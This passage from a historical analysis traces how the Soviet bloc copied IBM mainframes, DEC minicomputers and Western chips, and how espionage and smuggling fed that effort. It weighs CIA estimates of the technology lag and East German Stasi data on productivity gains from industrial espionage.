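The next task was to make IBM's operating systems run on the new hardware, and the results varied by model. An unmodified IBM operating system loaded and ran application programs without problems on the East German ES-1040. Hungarians tried to run a System/360 program on an ES-1020 and failed. The CIA took this as a sign that the ES-1020's designers had not fully reproduced IBM's logic, though a single failed attempt could have had other causes. The success on the ES-1040 is more informative, because an operating system uses far more of a computer's functions than most programs do.

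DOS ES and OS ES, the Soviet versions of IBM's operating systems, had all the main features of the originals. They even kept the commands and messages in English, which some operators had to look up in dictionaries. But Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc had taken about as long to adapt the systems as IBM had taken to write them. Small differences between the machines caused many faults. Young programmers disliked translating someone else's code, and few had tested a large system, a skill that is hard to learn from documents. Some of the problems remained after the bloc had delivered many computers.

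Copying still seems to have saved time, because programmers who took that long to adapt a working system would probably have taken longer to write an equally good one from scratch. The larger saving was in the application programs that a compatible operating system could run, and the CIA found that the Soviets had no difficulty getting those.

Disks, tapes and printers were harder to match because they depend on precise mechanical parts and good materials. Przhijalkovskiy lists shortages of magnetic coating, bearings, motors and the metal plates for disks. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the lag in high-performance disks at about ten years. The best tape drives in the Soviet bloc matched the recording density of equipment IBM had released 18 years earlier, in 1966. Western engineers told the CIA that without better disks, computers faster than about 5 million operations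 a second would be severely hampered. A faster processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

### The lag in the first two generations

IBM's first System/360s appeared in 1965, and the first Soviet ES-1020s reached customers seven years later, in 1972. The improved System/370 appeared in 1970 and 1971, and its Soviet counterpart, Ryad-2, began with the ES-1035 in 1977 and the ES-1060 in 1978. The CIA put the lag at seven to eight years for both generations.

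Those dates slightly understate the Soviet lag. In mid-1973 the ES-1020 was still in acceptance tests with a small number of users. The Soviet Ryad-2 computers that shipped in late 1979 still lacked virtual memory, which lets a program use disk space as if it were main memory. Virtual memory was the most important feature of the System/370, and IBM had offered it since 1972.

For ordinary users, the CIA added about four years to allow for quantity, quality and performance for the price. That brings the volume-adjusted lag to 11 or 12 years. The CIA did not explain how it reached four, but production figures that Przhijalkovskiy gives for Soviet and Bulgarian factories make it believable. Here they are grouped by generation:

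| Period | Ryad-1 and improved versions | Ryad-2 | Ryad-3 | Other ES models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–75 | 1,025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,025 |
| 1976–80 | 4,937 | 258 | 0 | 0 | 5,195 |
| Early 1980s | 1,518 | 3,827 | 120 | 0 | 5,465 |
| 1986–90 | 0 | 705 | 4,002 | 524 | 5,231 |

Deliveries of Ryad-2 began in 1977, but it made up only 5 percent of output in the late 1970s. It became the main product in the early 1980s, about a decade after the System/370 came out. High-priority buyers could get a new model soon after its release, but most buyers had to wait several years or accept an older one.

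Output also fell far short of the plan. The deputy chairman of the State Planning Commission had predicted 12,000 to 15,000 computers with integrated circuits in 1971–75. Soviet and Bulgarian factories had made only 1,025 ES machines by the end of 1975 and did not pass 12,000 until about 1986. The prediction also covered a separate series of computers for controlling industrial processes, but that series would have had to be enormous to make up the difference.

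### Did the lag widen?

In 1980 the CIA predicted that the Soviet bloc's lag in computers would grow. It put the bloc about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s and expected it to be using computers in the late 1980s comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of 15 years or more. Part of that increase comes from a change of measure, because the first figure was for products and the second for computers in use. Measured by first deliveries, the lag was no longer for the second generation of Soviet copies than for the first. The volume-adjusted lag was already 11 or 12 years in 1985, but there is no matching figure for the mid-1970s to show whether it had grown.

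The third generation, Ryad-3, is a better test of the forecast, and at first sight it contradicts it. The CIA suspected that Ryad-3 copied IBM's 303X and 4300 series, first delivered in 1978 and 1979. The first Ryad-3 model, the ES-1036, was in production by 1984, which would make the lag only five or six years.

The ES-1036 and the larger ES-1046 and ES-1066 were the easier half of Ryad-3. The System/370 used 24-bit addresses, which limit a program to 16 megabytes of memory. IBM was moving to longer addresses and had an operating system for them by 1983. Soviet designers planned three more models to follow IBM's change. Those models needed gate arrays, chips made in a standard pattern and wired for a particular purpose in the last stages of production. With older chips, the computers would have been too large, power-hungry and unreliable. The Soviet electronics industry did not mass-produce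 gate arrays in time, and the three models were never built. In 1995 a Moscow team tested the only ES-1181 ever made, a computer that went slightly beyond the 24-bit limit.

So the lag stayed at around seven years while Soviet factories could make chips good enough for IBM's design, and became open-ended once they could not. The forecast was more accurate for typical users. About three-quarters of the ES computers built in 1986–90 were Ryad-3 models. These were faster and had newer software than the System/370s of the early 1970s, but were still tied to the same basic architecture.

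### What the copies cost

In 1967 Dorodnitsyn estimated that developing Ryad would cost 10 billion rubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate. IBM spent about $5 billion developing the System/360. But Dorodnitsyn's figure was a forecast, and the official rate is a poor guide to real costs in the Soviet Union.

In 1973 the CIA estimated that an ES-1020 cost 600,000 rubles, nearly twice as much as the older Minsk-32, which had about the same computing power. The ES-1030 was several times faster but cost 900,000 rubles and required more highly skilled staff. Early prices reflected the cost of building prototypes, but they gave smaller organisations little reason to switch.

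Military requirements added to the cost. The Defence Ministry insisted that all ES hardware withstand shocks of 15 times the force of gravity. Przhijalkovskiy complains that this made the computers heavier and more expensive for everyone, although the ministry bought no more than a fifth of them. Levin defends the standards as good for quality but admits that the computers' reliability "leaved much to be desired", so the extra expense evidently did not solve the reliability problem.

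### What copying gained and what it locked in

The Soviet Union got the standard family of computers it wanted, the ES series. Soviet and Bulgarian factories made 16,919 ES machines, compared with 454 BESM-6s and 3,906 transistorised Minsk computers of all models. In 1979 about 72 percent of Soviet computers belonged to the ES series. Users could choose from six programming languages, move programs between models and use a huge stock of Western software. By the mid-1980s the Soviet bloc was using most of the system software IBM had released before 1978.

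The Soviets had IBM's software but did not use it well. In 1980 the CIA found that they had been slow to provide the manuals, maintenance and customer support at which IBM excelled. It also found that they had added nothing significant to IBM's operating systems, partly because they had few skilled systems programmers, who did not fully understand why IBM had built the systems as it had.

Abandoning IBM's design became more expensive as users wrote more programs for it. When the designers planned Ryad-3, they expected users' own software to be worth $10–12 billion by 1985. At the time, the electronics industry did not want to make gate arrays, because it could not profit from producing hundreds of types in small numbers. It proposed building the computers from a few standard microprocessors instead. The designers refused, because the new machines would have been incompatible with both IBM's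 and their own earlier ones. They built what they could from existing chips and waited for gate arrays. Przhijalkovskiy admits that this meant falling further and further behind, but says nobody could see another solution.

The seven-year lag in both of the first two generations fits Chris Miller's argument that copying keeps the copier behind. But copying IBM's architecture did not by itself make a manufacturer lag. The American company Amdahl and the Japanese companies Fujitsu and Hitachi also built computers compatible with the System/370, and from 1976 Amdahl and Fujitsu were using gate arrays, before IBM did. These companies had better chips than the Soviet designers, who fell further behind each time IBM added a feature that required better ones.

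Copying also became harder because IBM was moving more of its operating systems into secret microprograms, so Soviet engineers could learn less from its published manuals. The CIA expected the Soviet bloc to respond by spying on IBM itself.

Following IBM also made the programme's engineers less willing to try other approaches. Levin describes networks in which small computers handled the terminals and ES mainframes did the heavy calculations, much as Lebedev had wanted in 1967. These worked better than the clumsy networks that used only mainframes, but the institute in charge of Ryad took no interest because they did not fit its usual way of adapting IBM's software. ES systems with large numbers of interactive terminals became available only in 1985–87, when personal computers were already replacing them. Users valued compatibility, so Lebedev was probably wrong about that, but he was right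 about terminals.

Work on a fourth generation, approved in 1987, ended when the Soviet economy collapsed. By one estimate, about 5,000 ES computers were still running in 1999. About 1,500 users had replaced their ES computers with cheap second-hand IBM 4381s, and Russian companies founded by former Ryad engineers moved old ES programs to IBM machines.

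## The Soviet copies of DEC minicomputers and Western chips

Minicomputers are smaller and cheaper than mainframes, so an organisation can afford to dedicate one to a single job. They controlled machinery in factories and recorded measurements in laboratories. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) places them between mainframes and personal computers, and says they often collected data and handled communications in larger networks. Lebedev had asked for more small computers in 1967, but the Soviet bloc began a joint programme to build them only in 1974, two years after the first Ryad mainframes reached customers.

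The programme mainly copied the PDP-11, which the American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had introduced in 1970. As with IBM's mainframes, the attraction was probably software. *Soviet PDP-11 Clones* describes this as the usual explanation for Soviet cloning. Scientists and engineers across the West wrote programs for the PDP-11, and it ran the popular UNIX operating system as well as DEC's own.

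### The SM series

The Soviet Union developed the first four models of the new family, the SM series. Only two of them followed DEC.

| Model | Modelled on | Runs the original's software | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM-1 | Hewlett-Packard HP 2100 | No | 130,000 |
| SM-2 | Hewlett-Packard HP 2100 | No | 155,000 |
| SM-3 | Smaller PDP-11s | Yes | 135,000 |
| SM-4 | Smaller PDP-11s | Yes | 215,000 |

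The SM-1 and SM-2 borrowed Hewlett-Packard's architecture but could not run its programs, which the CIA considered unusual for Soviet copies. This may not have mattered much to buyers, because the two models mainly controlled industrial processes, and factories often need programs written for their own equipment. Borrowing the architecture still saved the engineers from having to design their own.

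The SM-3 and SM-4 were for small scientific and engineering jobs, and they ran DEC's software without modification. An SM-4 with enough memory could run RSX-11M, one of DEC's larger operating systems. IBM's operating systems had been much harder to adapt for Ryad, probably in part because IBM's mainframes were more complicated than the PDP-11.

In 1985 the CIA put the Soviet lag in 16-bit minicomputers at four to six years, based on the dates of first installations, and said that accounting for quality and quantity would add several years. In 1979 Soviet officials admitted that the SM production line had problems with yield and reliability, but hoped to make 1,000 machines a year by 1982. By the autumn of 1981, the Kiev plant expected to make 1,500 SM-4s that year. DEC had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed worldwide by the end of 1981.

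Those last two figures exaggerate the gap, because one is a year's planned output and the other is the total DEC had installed over about a decade. DEC's average was about 10,000 machines a year, nearly seven times the Kiev plan, and its output in 1981 was probably higher. On the other hand, six other countries in Eastern Europe, and Cuba, were also making PDP-11 copies. Even so, the SM was the main minicomputer series for the whole Soviet Union, and a few thousand machines a year would have met little of the country's need.

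The ministries also hindered each other. The instrument-making ministry built the SM series with chips from the electronics ministry. The electronics ministry then decided to make and sell its own DEC copies. The CIA expected serious conflict if the electronics ministry started competing with its customer.

### From the PDP-11 to the VAX

In 1983 the SM-1420 began to replace the SM-4. The CIA estimated its speed at 400,000 operations a second and thought it might be a copy of the PDP-11/44, which would put it only three years behind. But it also resembles the PDP-11/45, which dates from 1972 and would put it 11 years behind. DEC sold so many overlapping PDP-11 models that the estimated lag can depend on which one is chosen for comparison.

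A program on DEC's 16-bit PDP-11 could directly address only 64 kilobytes of memory at a time, which became a serious limit as programs grew. DEC removed this limit with the VAX, a 32-bit minicomputer that came out in 1978. The first model, the VAX-11/780, needed 23 circuit boards for its central processor. The CIA thought Soviet engineers would find the later VAX-11/750 easier to copy because its processor fitted on four boards. The agency predicted a VAX-compatible Soviet machine by the end of 1985.

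The forecast was about right for a first machine, but not for a supply of them. Wellman's *A Chip in the Curtain* (1989) cites a 1985 report that production of a VAX-11 equivalent had begun in Kiev, and that the copy was less powerful than the original. In September 1987 Moscow radio announced that a plant in Vilnius had just started making another VAX-compatible machine, the SM-1700. The plant expected to finish "several scores" by the end of the year. The first Soviet VAX equivalent therefore came seven years after DEC's original, and the Vilnius machine nine years after.

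East Germany copied a later model, the MicroVAX II of 1985, and began series production of its version in 1990. DEC's engineers knew their machines were being copied, and they left a message in mangled Russian on an unused corner of a MicroVAX processor chip, apparently meant to read "VAX – when you care enough to steal the very best".

### Copying a chip layer by layer

Soviet engineers had been copying American chips since the early 1960s. CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) recounts that the semiconductor specialist Boris Malin returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania with an SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits Texas Instruments sold. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, put it under a microscope in front of Malin and other engineers and told them to copy it.

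A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors in the silicon at the bottom and metal wiring on top. To copy one, engineers open its package, photograph the top layer through a microscope, strip that layer off with acid, and repeat the process for the layers below. They line up the photographs to see where each transistor is and what it connects to, then draw a circuit diagram and work out what each part does. Finally, they draw new masks (the stencils for printing each layer) to suit their own production equipment.

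The Bucy Report had pointed out that a finished chip reveals little about how to manufacture it. Copiers have to find furnace temperatures and processing times that work in their own factory, usually by trial and error. The CIA estimated in 1985 that a team needed one to four years to reverse-engineer a microprocessor, a chip containing a computer's central processor. In 1987 it estimated that adapting an American chip and getting it into pilot production took a minimum of just over three years. But copying software took almost no time, since even a novice could duplicate a program once the Soviets had one copy.

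The K580 shows how well copying could work on a simple chip. Its original, the Intel 8080, came out in April 1974 and had roughly 5,000 transistors. The CIA dated the Soviet version to 1978, and by 1979 it was in a Soviet computer, the SM-1800. The first K580s came in a 48-pin package shaped differently from Intel's. A later version, the KR580IK80A, had the same 40 pins in the same order as Intel's 8080A, so either chip fit the same socket. An American government report enclosed with *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) noted that the Soviets had even included Intel's part number in their own.

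The Soviet chip ran the Intel 8080's software but was not an exact copy. When an outside device interrupts the processor in a particular way, the Soviet chip can get stuck in a loop that the Intel chip avoids. Most users would never have noticed, because the chip that normally manages interrupts prevents the problem. The only other known copy with this fault is Romanian, so the Soviet and Romanian chips probably share an origin.

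Soviet factories also copied more than a dozen of the Intel chips that connect a processor to keyboards, screens and disks. The copied processor and these chips went into terminals, industrial controllers, school computers and machines that hobbyists built at home. The 8080 was already old by the early 1980s, but its age hardly matters in a simple controller. The Kvazar plant in Kyiv still had the Soviet version on its price list in July 2026.

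Most Soviet microprocessors followed American models, and individual copies appeared four to seven years after their originals. The CIA summarised the lag as four to six years. But the 1801 series, which appeared in 1980, ran PDP-11 programs on processors that Soviet engineers had designed themselves, whereas the SM-1 had an American design but no American software. The 1801s were among the most widely used Soviet microprocessors of the decade, especially in military equipment.

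### Processors in slices

Most of the 20 types of Soviet microprocessor that the CIA identified in 1985 were bit-slice chips, which each do only part of a processor's work. Four chips that each handle four bits can pass results to one another and act as one 16-bit processor.

This arrangement takes up more space, costs more and is less reliable than a single chip, but it is easier to make. A speck of dust or a flaw in the silicon can ruin a chip, and a large chip is more likely to contain one. Suppose flaws occur at random and half of all small chips have none. A chip four times as large works only if all four of its quarters are free of flaws, which happens one time in 16. Silicon big enough for 16 large chips would produce one working processor on average. The same silicon cut into 64 small chips would produce 32 good ones, enough for eight four-chip processors.

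Western companies also sold bit-slice processors, mainly for jobs that needed very fast circuits. They made their single-chip processors with metal oxide semiconductor (MOS) technology, which was dense and cheap, but did not use it for bit slices because that was inefficient. Soviet factories did make MOS bit slices. The CIA took this as a sign that the factories were poor at making large chips, and it is hard to think of another good reason for the choice.

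### How low volume kept yields low

A chip factory's yield is the share of its chips that work. Manufacturers raise it by finding out which production steps cause the most rejects, which requires many rejects to study. If a fault affects one chip in 200, a factory that makes a million chips will see it 5,000 times and can trace it to a particular machine or batch of chemicals, while a factory that makes 2,000 chips will see it about ten times, mixed in with other faults. Big American manufacturers attributed a large part of their high yields to their large volumes.

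Non-communist companies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected from fragmentary information that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or between 60,000 and 600,000. Divided evenly among 20 types, that is 3,000 to 30,000 of each. The types also used many different production processes, so experience with one did not always help with another. The CIA thought the variety was sensible because it let designers choose between speed, power consumption and resistance to radiation, but the variety must also have made it harder to learn to produce any one type well.

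Low yields in turn limited the number of usable chips. In 1987 the CIA quoted an estimate that the Soviet industry could have made more than ten times as many chips in its existing buildings with American equipment and processes.

Soviet manufacturers found ways to use imperfect chips. The Angstrem plant near Moscow made a 64-kilobit memory chip, the K573RF3, that often had defective memory cells. According to CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC’s in the USSR*, the plant blocked off the damaged area and sold the rest as a chip with half or a quarter of the capacity, as Intel had done with one of its early memory chips. Users could rewrite the Soviet chip only ten times, compared with about 1,000 times for early Intel equivalents.

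The Soviet armed forces suffered less from low production volume. They put new chips into weapons while factories were still making prototypes, whereas the United States usually waited for full production. They could also make up for unreliable parts by using more of them: Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three computers, while the American Minuteman carried one. Individual computers failed in flight tests, but up to 1985 the CIA knew of no test that had failed as a result.

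### Copying denser chips

The number of components on a chip grew quickly. Angstrem's 16-kilobit memory chip had 68,955, its 64-kilobit chip 279,618 and its 256-kilobit chip 831,550. The report that Gates sent out in September 1985 predicted that this growth would soon make chips harder for the Soviets to copy. They would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and master more complicated production steps. Each copy would take longer and require better Western equipment, so the gap in microelectronics would widen.

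According to Wellman, an engineer copying a chip can easily recognise a single logic gate, the basic circuit that combines two signals into one, but will struggle to see what that gate is for when it is one of a million. Some connections are dummies, others are spares that take over when something fails, and the manufacturer may have complicated the design to deter imitators. An engineer could still work out a 64-kilobit chip by hand, although the drawings would cover a basketball court. Beyond that size, engineers needed powerful computers, which Soviet designers were short of because the country made too few good chips. Wellman thought they might do better to design their own chips.

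The copies also came late. Wellman estimates that memory chip capacity quadrupled about every two and a half years. If a copy took at least three years to reach pilot production, as the CIA believed, the original's successor was already on sale in the West before the copy appeared.

Memory chips offer the best test of the prediction, because their capacity is easy to compare:

| Capacity (kilobits) | Western production | Soviet production |
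|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1974 | Mid-1975 |
| 16 | 1977 | 1978 |
| 64 | About 1979 | Samples by the early 1980s; yields still low in 1987 |
| 256 | By 1984 | Experimental batches, 1986–88 |

The early dates come from CPU Shack's history of Angstrem and imply a much shorter lag in memory chips than the three to five years the CIA estimated. Both may be right, because Angstrem was a pilot plant that developed production methods and passed them to other factories, so its first chips reached few users. A source told the CIA that supplies of 16-kilobit chips were adequate in mid-1980, three years after Intel's chip came out and two years after Angstrem's.

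Soviet production stalled at 256-kilobit memory chips. The CIA had predicted in March 1985 that the Soviet Union would not produce them until the late 1980s. In 1987 it reported that series production was beginning, but this was too optimistic. Angstrem made very few between 1986 and 1988, with very low yields, and marked them all as experimental. In late 1988 it was decided to put East German silicon into the Soviet packages instead. By then Western companies had been making 256-kilobit chips for at least four years and had moved on to higher-capacity ones. Wellman estimated that the Soviet bloc was at least two generations, or about five years, behind in memory, which is at the top of the CIA's earlier range.

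The gap did widen, but the 1985 report was only partly right about why. Angstrem could design the Soviet 256-kilobit chip but could not make enough working ones. Tracing a memory chip is not the main difficulty, because the chip is mostly one small circuit repeated hundreds of thousands of times. The Soviet chip was also not an exact copy, since it refreshed its stored data differently from the Western version.

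Processors have fewer repeated circuits, so they are a fairer test of whether tracing had become too hard. Soviet bloc engineers were still copying them at the end of the 1980s. A plant in Voronezh made versions of DEC's last two PDP-11 processors, which used several chips on a ceramic base. Surviving examples are dated 1988 and 1989, and workers appear to have soldered the later processor's chips on by hand. A Soviet copy of a DEC processor board has American memory chips dated 1986. On other chips, somebody had ground off the maker's name and written a Soviet part number in marker pen.

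### Was the lag really shorter than in mainframes?

A 1985 CIA report put the Soviet lag at four to six years for minicomputers and seven to eight for mainframes, counting both from first deliveries. The shorter lag for minicomputers may partly reflect how the CIA made the comparisons. It compared mainframes by generation, starting with IBM's first System/360s, but minicomputers model by model. For example, it thought the original SM-4 might be a copy of the PDP-11/40, which DEC began delivering in 1973, three years after the first PDP-11.

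Comparing the first members of each family removes most of the difference:

| Family | First American model | First compatible Soviet model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 | 1965 | 1972 | 7 years |
| PDP-11 | 1970 | About 1978 | About 8 years |
| VAX | 1978 | 1985–87 | 7–9 years |

The shorter figure still mattered to buyers of the SM-4, who got a machine similar to one DEC had sold about five years earlier. It is a weaker measure of how quickly Soviet engineers could copy. They took about four years from the start of the minicomputer programme to the SM-4, and about five from the choice of IBM's design to the first ES-1020. Saving a year on a much simpler machine is a small improvement, though the SM-4 did run DEC's software better than the ES-1020 ran IBM's.

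Chips had a shorter lag than computers partly because engineers needed suitable chips before they could build a copied computer, and then they still had to design boards, test the machine and get disks to work with it. A few hundred chips from a pilot plant also count as a first delivery, although they would equip few computers. For minicomputers, the CIA added "several more years" for quality and quantity. If that meant about four years, as it did for mainframes, the lag would be eight to ten years. That is still less than the 11 or 12 years for mainframes, but both figures depend on which American model the CIA chose for comparison.

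## What espionage and smuggling gained the Soviet Union and East Germany

Soviet engineers could buy some of IBM's manuals in bookshops. The machines that make and test chips were harder to get, so the Soviet government used spies, trade officials and smugglers to obtain them. The fullest public account of what the Soviets acquired is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The report describes one Soviet programme that sought single samples and documents to help weapon designers, and another that sought production equipment in quantity.

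Many of the figures come from Soviet sources. In 1981 and early 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who worked on Western technology, passed thousands of documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell and shared the documents with Washington. He is the KGB insider to whom Lind and Mastanduno trace the Defense Department's numbers, although the report does not name him. Vetrov was in prison by the spring of 1982, so the figures for later years must have come from other sources.

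### Ordering samples and documents

The Military Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian) coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons. Soviet rules required designers to compare each project with the best Western equivalent before approval, and again as the design advanced. Designers who wanted the Western item could request it. Twelve industrial ministries sent these requests to the commission, which assigned each one a priority, a spending limit and an organization to collect the item. These organizations included the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), allied intelligence services in Eastern Europe, the Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Foreign Trade. The ministries later reported how much the material had saved them.

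In the mid-1970s, for example, the radio ministry ordered documents on three IBM System/370 models for use in Ryad. In the early 1980s the electronics ministry asked for an American machine that tests memory chips, and the commission allowed up to 4.5 million rubles for it. The collectors got the tester, and copying its design saved an estimated several hundred man-years of work.

The commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year for such purchases, a sum the Defense Department valued at $1.4 billion in 1980. Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests, or about 700 a year. By the early 1980s the ministries were making more than 3,500 requests every year, and the collectors met roughly a third of them, some only in part.

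The Office of the Secretary of Defense saw the two-thirds of requests that went unmet as a strong sign that Western security and export controls had some effect. That is plausible, but requests were growing by about 15 percent a year, and some probably failed for reasons unrelated to controls. About 30 percent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant seem to have been under no Western control.

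The collectors brought in over 400,000 documents and 30,000 pieces of hardware in 1976–80, but Soviet designers used only about a fifth of the documents and half of the hardware to improve Soviet equipment. Officials rated only 5 to 10 percent of the fulfilled requests, or between 175 and 350 in five years, as most significant for military research. The intelligence services were involved in about 90 percent of those.

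Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter were among the most valuable the Soviet Union acquired. By Soviet estimates, they saved five years of development and 35 million rubles on radars for the latest Soviet fighters. Western material could shorten research by up to two years on a project already well under way and up to five on one that had just begun. Even so, the Soviet Union took about as long as before to get a new weapon into service, but the weapons became more sophisticated and the savings freed resources for other projects.

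The ministries estimated that they saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs in 1976–80, while the commission set aside about 2.5 billion for purchases over the same five years. The difference is not a fair measure of loss, because the commission probably did not spend the whole fund, since so many requests went unmet, and the savings leave out capital costs and the value of better weapons. However, Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings to make themselves look important. The Defense Department knew this and still considered the figures conservative, partly because the ministries counted each saving for only one year.

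### Equipping the chip factories

The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought production equipment in much larger quantities. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s they acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, covering every stage from preparing the silicon to testing the finished chip. In one year of the early 1970s, their illegal purchases included 30 crystal pullers for growing silicon, 99 diffusion furnaces for adding impurities that change how it conducts electricity, and 10 mask aligners for positioning the stencils for each layer.

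Some of the 2,500 machines were not under export control, so the total overstates the smuggling. The Soviet Union also bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon legally until Western governments restricted it in 1980, then got it through smugglers. Trading companies shipped finished chips east as well, perhaps as many as 100 million a year. A factory that can get American chips does not need to copy them, but it depends on continued shipments.

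After reviewing these acquisitions, the Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that controlling dual-use products was as important as controlling design know-how. The Bucy Report had advised lifting controls on most products. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because many of the products that worried the Defense Department in 1985 were machines for making other products. Soviet engineers copied one complete set of printed circuit board manufacturing equipment for use on 11 production lines, whereas a finished computer would have taught them much less about production.

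The Soviet Union wanted computers like DEC's VAX to help design chips. In late 1983 Richard Mueller, a West German trader, tried to send it seven VAX computers, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment on the way. Mueller had been supplying the Soviets since 1978 with computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

The most notorious sale was of milling machines for submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, supplied them in the early 1980s, and the Norwegian arms company Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. A precisely shaped propeller makes less noise, so the submarine is harder to find. The sale became a public scandal in 1987, and Congress imposed sanctions the following year. It is hard to establish how much quieter the machines made Soviet submarines, because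 Soviet engineers were already trying to reduce noise in other ways. The 1985 report lists a Western acoustic analyser among the items that had helped this work.

### How far did the Western lead shrink?

According to a Defense Department estimate in the 1985 report, the Western lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s, largely because of the equipment the Soviet Union had acquired.

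Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger released the report, but the CIA may have written it. Gates, who then ran the CIA's analysis, sent copies to sympathetic readers and hinted that they might find "the graphics and style familiar". One copy went to the Heritage Foundation, which, like Weinberger's department, wanted tighter export controls. Evidence that the Soviet Union was closing the gap with Western equipment strengthened the department's case. The report ends with a call for strict control of key dual-use products.

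The figure for the mid-1980s is believable because it matches the CIA's separate estimate for microprocessors. The earlier figure, a lag of 10 to 12 years, is harder to accept because the first Soviet 4-kilobit memory chips and copies of Intel's 8080 came only one to four years after the originals. It makes sense only if it describes what ordinary factories could produce in quantity. If the earlier figure measured volume production and the later one measured first deliveries, much of the apparent progress came from changing the measure.

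The acquired equipment must have helped, because Soviet factories could not have made many of their chips without it. But a very large gap in production remained. In 1987, after several thousand machines had already arrived, the CIA estimated that American equipment and processes might still increase Soviet output tenfold.

### Measuring East Germany's gains

East Germany offers a better test, because economists can compare its spies' records with its industrial statistics. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, made this comparison for 1970 to 1989 using the files of the Ministry for State Security (Stasi). They estimate that without industrial espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity was 30 percent of the West German level, for example, it would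 have been 26 percent without the spying.

The Stasi's database survived the collapse of the regime by luck. In a draft of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used its 189,725 entries on scientific and technical information. Each entry gives the date, the source and keywords that a Stasi evaluator chose. The two economists matched as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industries. An item labelled "electrochemistry" counted towards both chemicals and electronics. About two-thirds of the items they could assign to an industry concerned computers and electronics.

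They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. They then checked whether the productivity gap narrowed more in industries about which the Stasi had recently learned a lot. In simplified form, their equation is:

*change in gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received over the last three years ÷ output) + η × patent gap − θ × current gap + industry effect + period effect*

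The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity, so a negative ρ means espionage narrowed it. The patent gap is a proxy for the difference between the two countries' own research. The current gap controls for the tendency of industries that are further behind to catch up faster. The industry effect controls for any steady trend in one industry, and the period effect controls for whatever affected all industries at once.

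In the draft, the information flow had a standard deviation, or typical variation, of 1.4 items per million euros of output. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), a think tank's summary of the published paper, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the flow reduced the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points.

The Stasi chose its targets, which could distort the estimate. The equation would understate the benefit of espionage if the Stasi spied most on industries that were about to fall further behind, and overstate it if the Stasi favoured industries that were about to catch up anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only the flow of information they could predict from informants who were already active in 1970. They also used the drop in information after productive informants stopped reporting,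 perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. In the draft, both methods gave larger estimates than the original analysis.

As a further check, they tested whether the information the Stasi received was related to productivity growth in 18 other developed countries, measured against West Germany's. East Germany did not share its secrets with those countries, so there should have been no connection, and overall they found none.

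The result is still uncertain because it rests on only 16 industries. In the online appendix to *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson repeat the calculation with output per worker instead of total factor productivity. The estimated benefit of espionage is still positive, but their test for small numbers of industries shows that chance alone would produce an estimate that strong about one time in eight. With one-year periods instead of three-year ones, the estimate based on departing informants changes sign, although departures predict the flow of information poorly over such short periods. The evidence that espionage brought some benefit is reasonably good, but the 13.3 percent estimate is imprecise.

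Most of the gain came from relatively few items, as in the Soviet case. From 1980 the Stasi graded some of its information and rated less than 3 percent of the graded items "very valuable". In the draft's estimates, those items had by far the largest effect on productivity, while items of average value, the great majority, had no detectable effect. Oddly, the lowest-graded items also seemed to help, which suggests that either the grades or the estimates are unreliable.

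### Why the gains were largest near the frontier

Stolen information helped most in industries where East Germany's productivity was already close to West Germany's. In the Glitz and Meyersson draft, the effect of an additional item of information was about six times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gaps as in the quarter with gaps just above the median. In the quarter with the largest gaps, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

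Their explanation is that engineers near the frontier were better able to use what they received. An engineer who already runs a similar process may be missing only one recipe or measurement, and a document can supply it. In a factory far behind the frontier, the same document may require equipment the factory does not have and skills its workers have not learned. This supports the view that limited ability to absorb technology held embargoed countries back more than limited access to it.

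The industries near the frontier were not the high-technology ones, though. These averages for 1970 to 1989 come from the Glitz and Meyersson appendix, with its logarithms converted into ratios:

| Industry | Items received over three years, per million euros of output | West German output per worker as a multiple of East German |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and water | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Coking and petroleum | 0.23 | 1.2 |
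| Mining | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| Food and tobacco | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Machine building | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| Chemicals | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Computers and electronics | 5.3 | 7.2 |

The Stasi concentrated on electronics, one of the industries in which East Germany was furthest behind. The effect per item was probably largest in industries such as mining and food processing, on which the Stasi collected little. The high average there could come from a few good items or from an unrelated improvement that happened to follow them. The frontier result is therefore weaker evidence about high technology than it first appears.

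The electronics industry may still have gained a good deal in total because it received so much information. In the draft, East Germany's productivity gap in electronics widened between 1972 and 1989 despite the espionage, but Glitz and Meyersson calculated that it would have widened considerably more without it.

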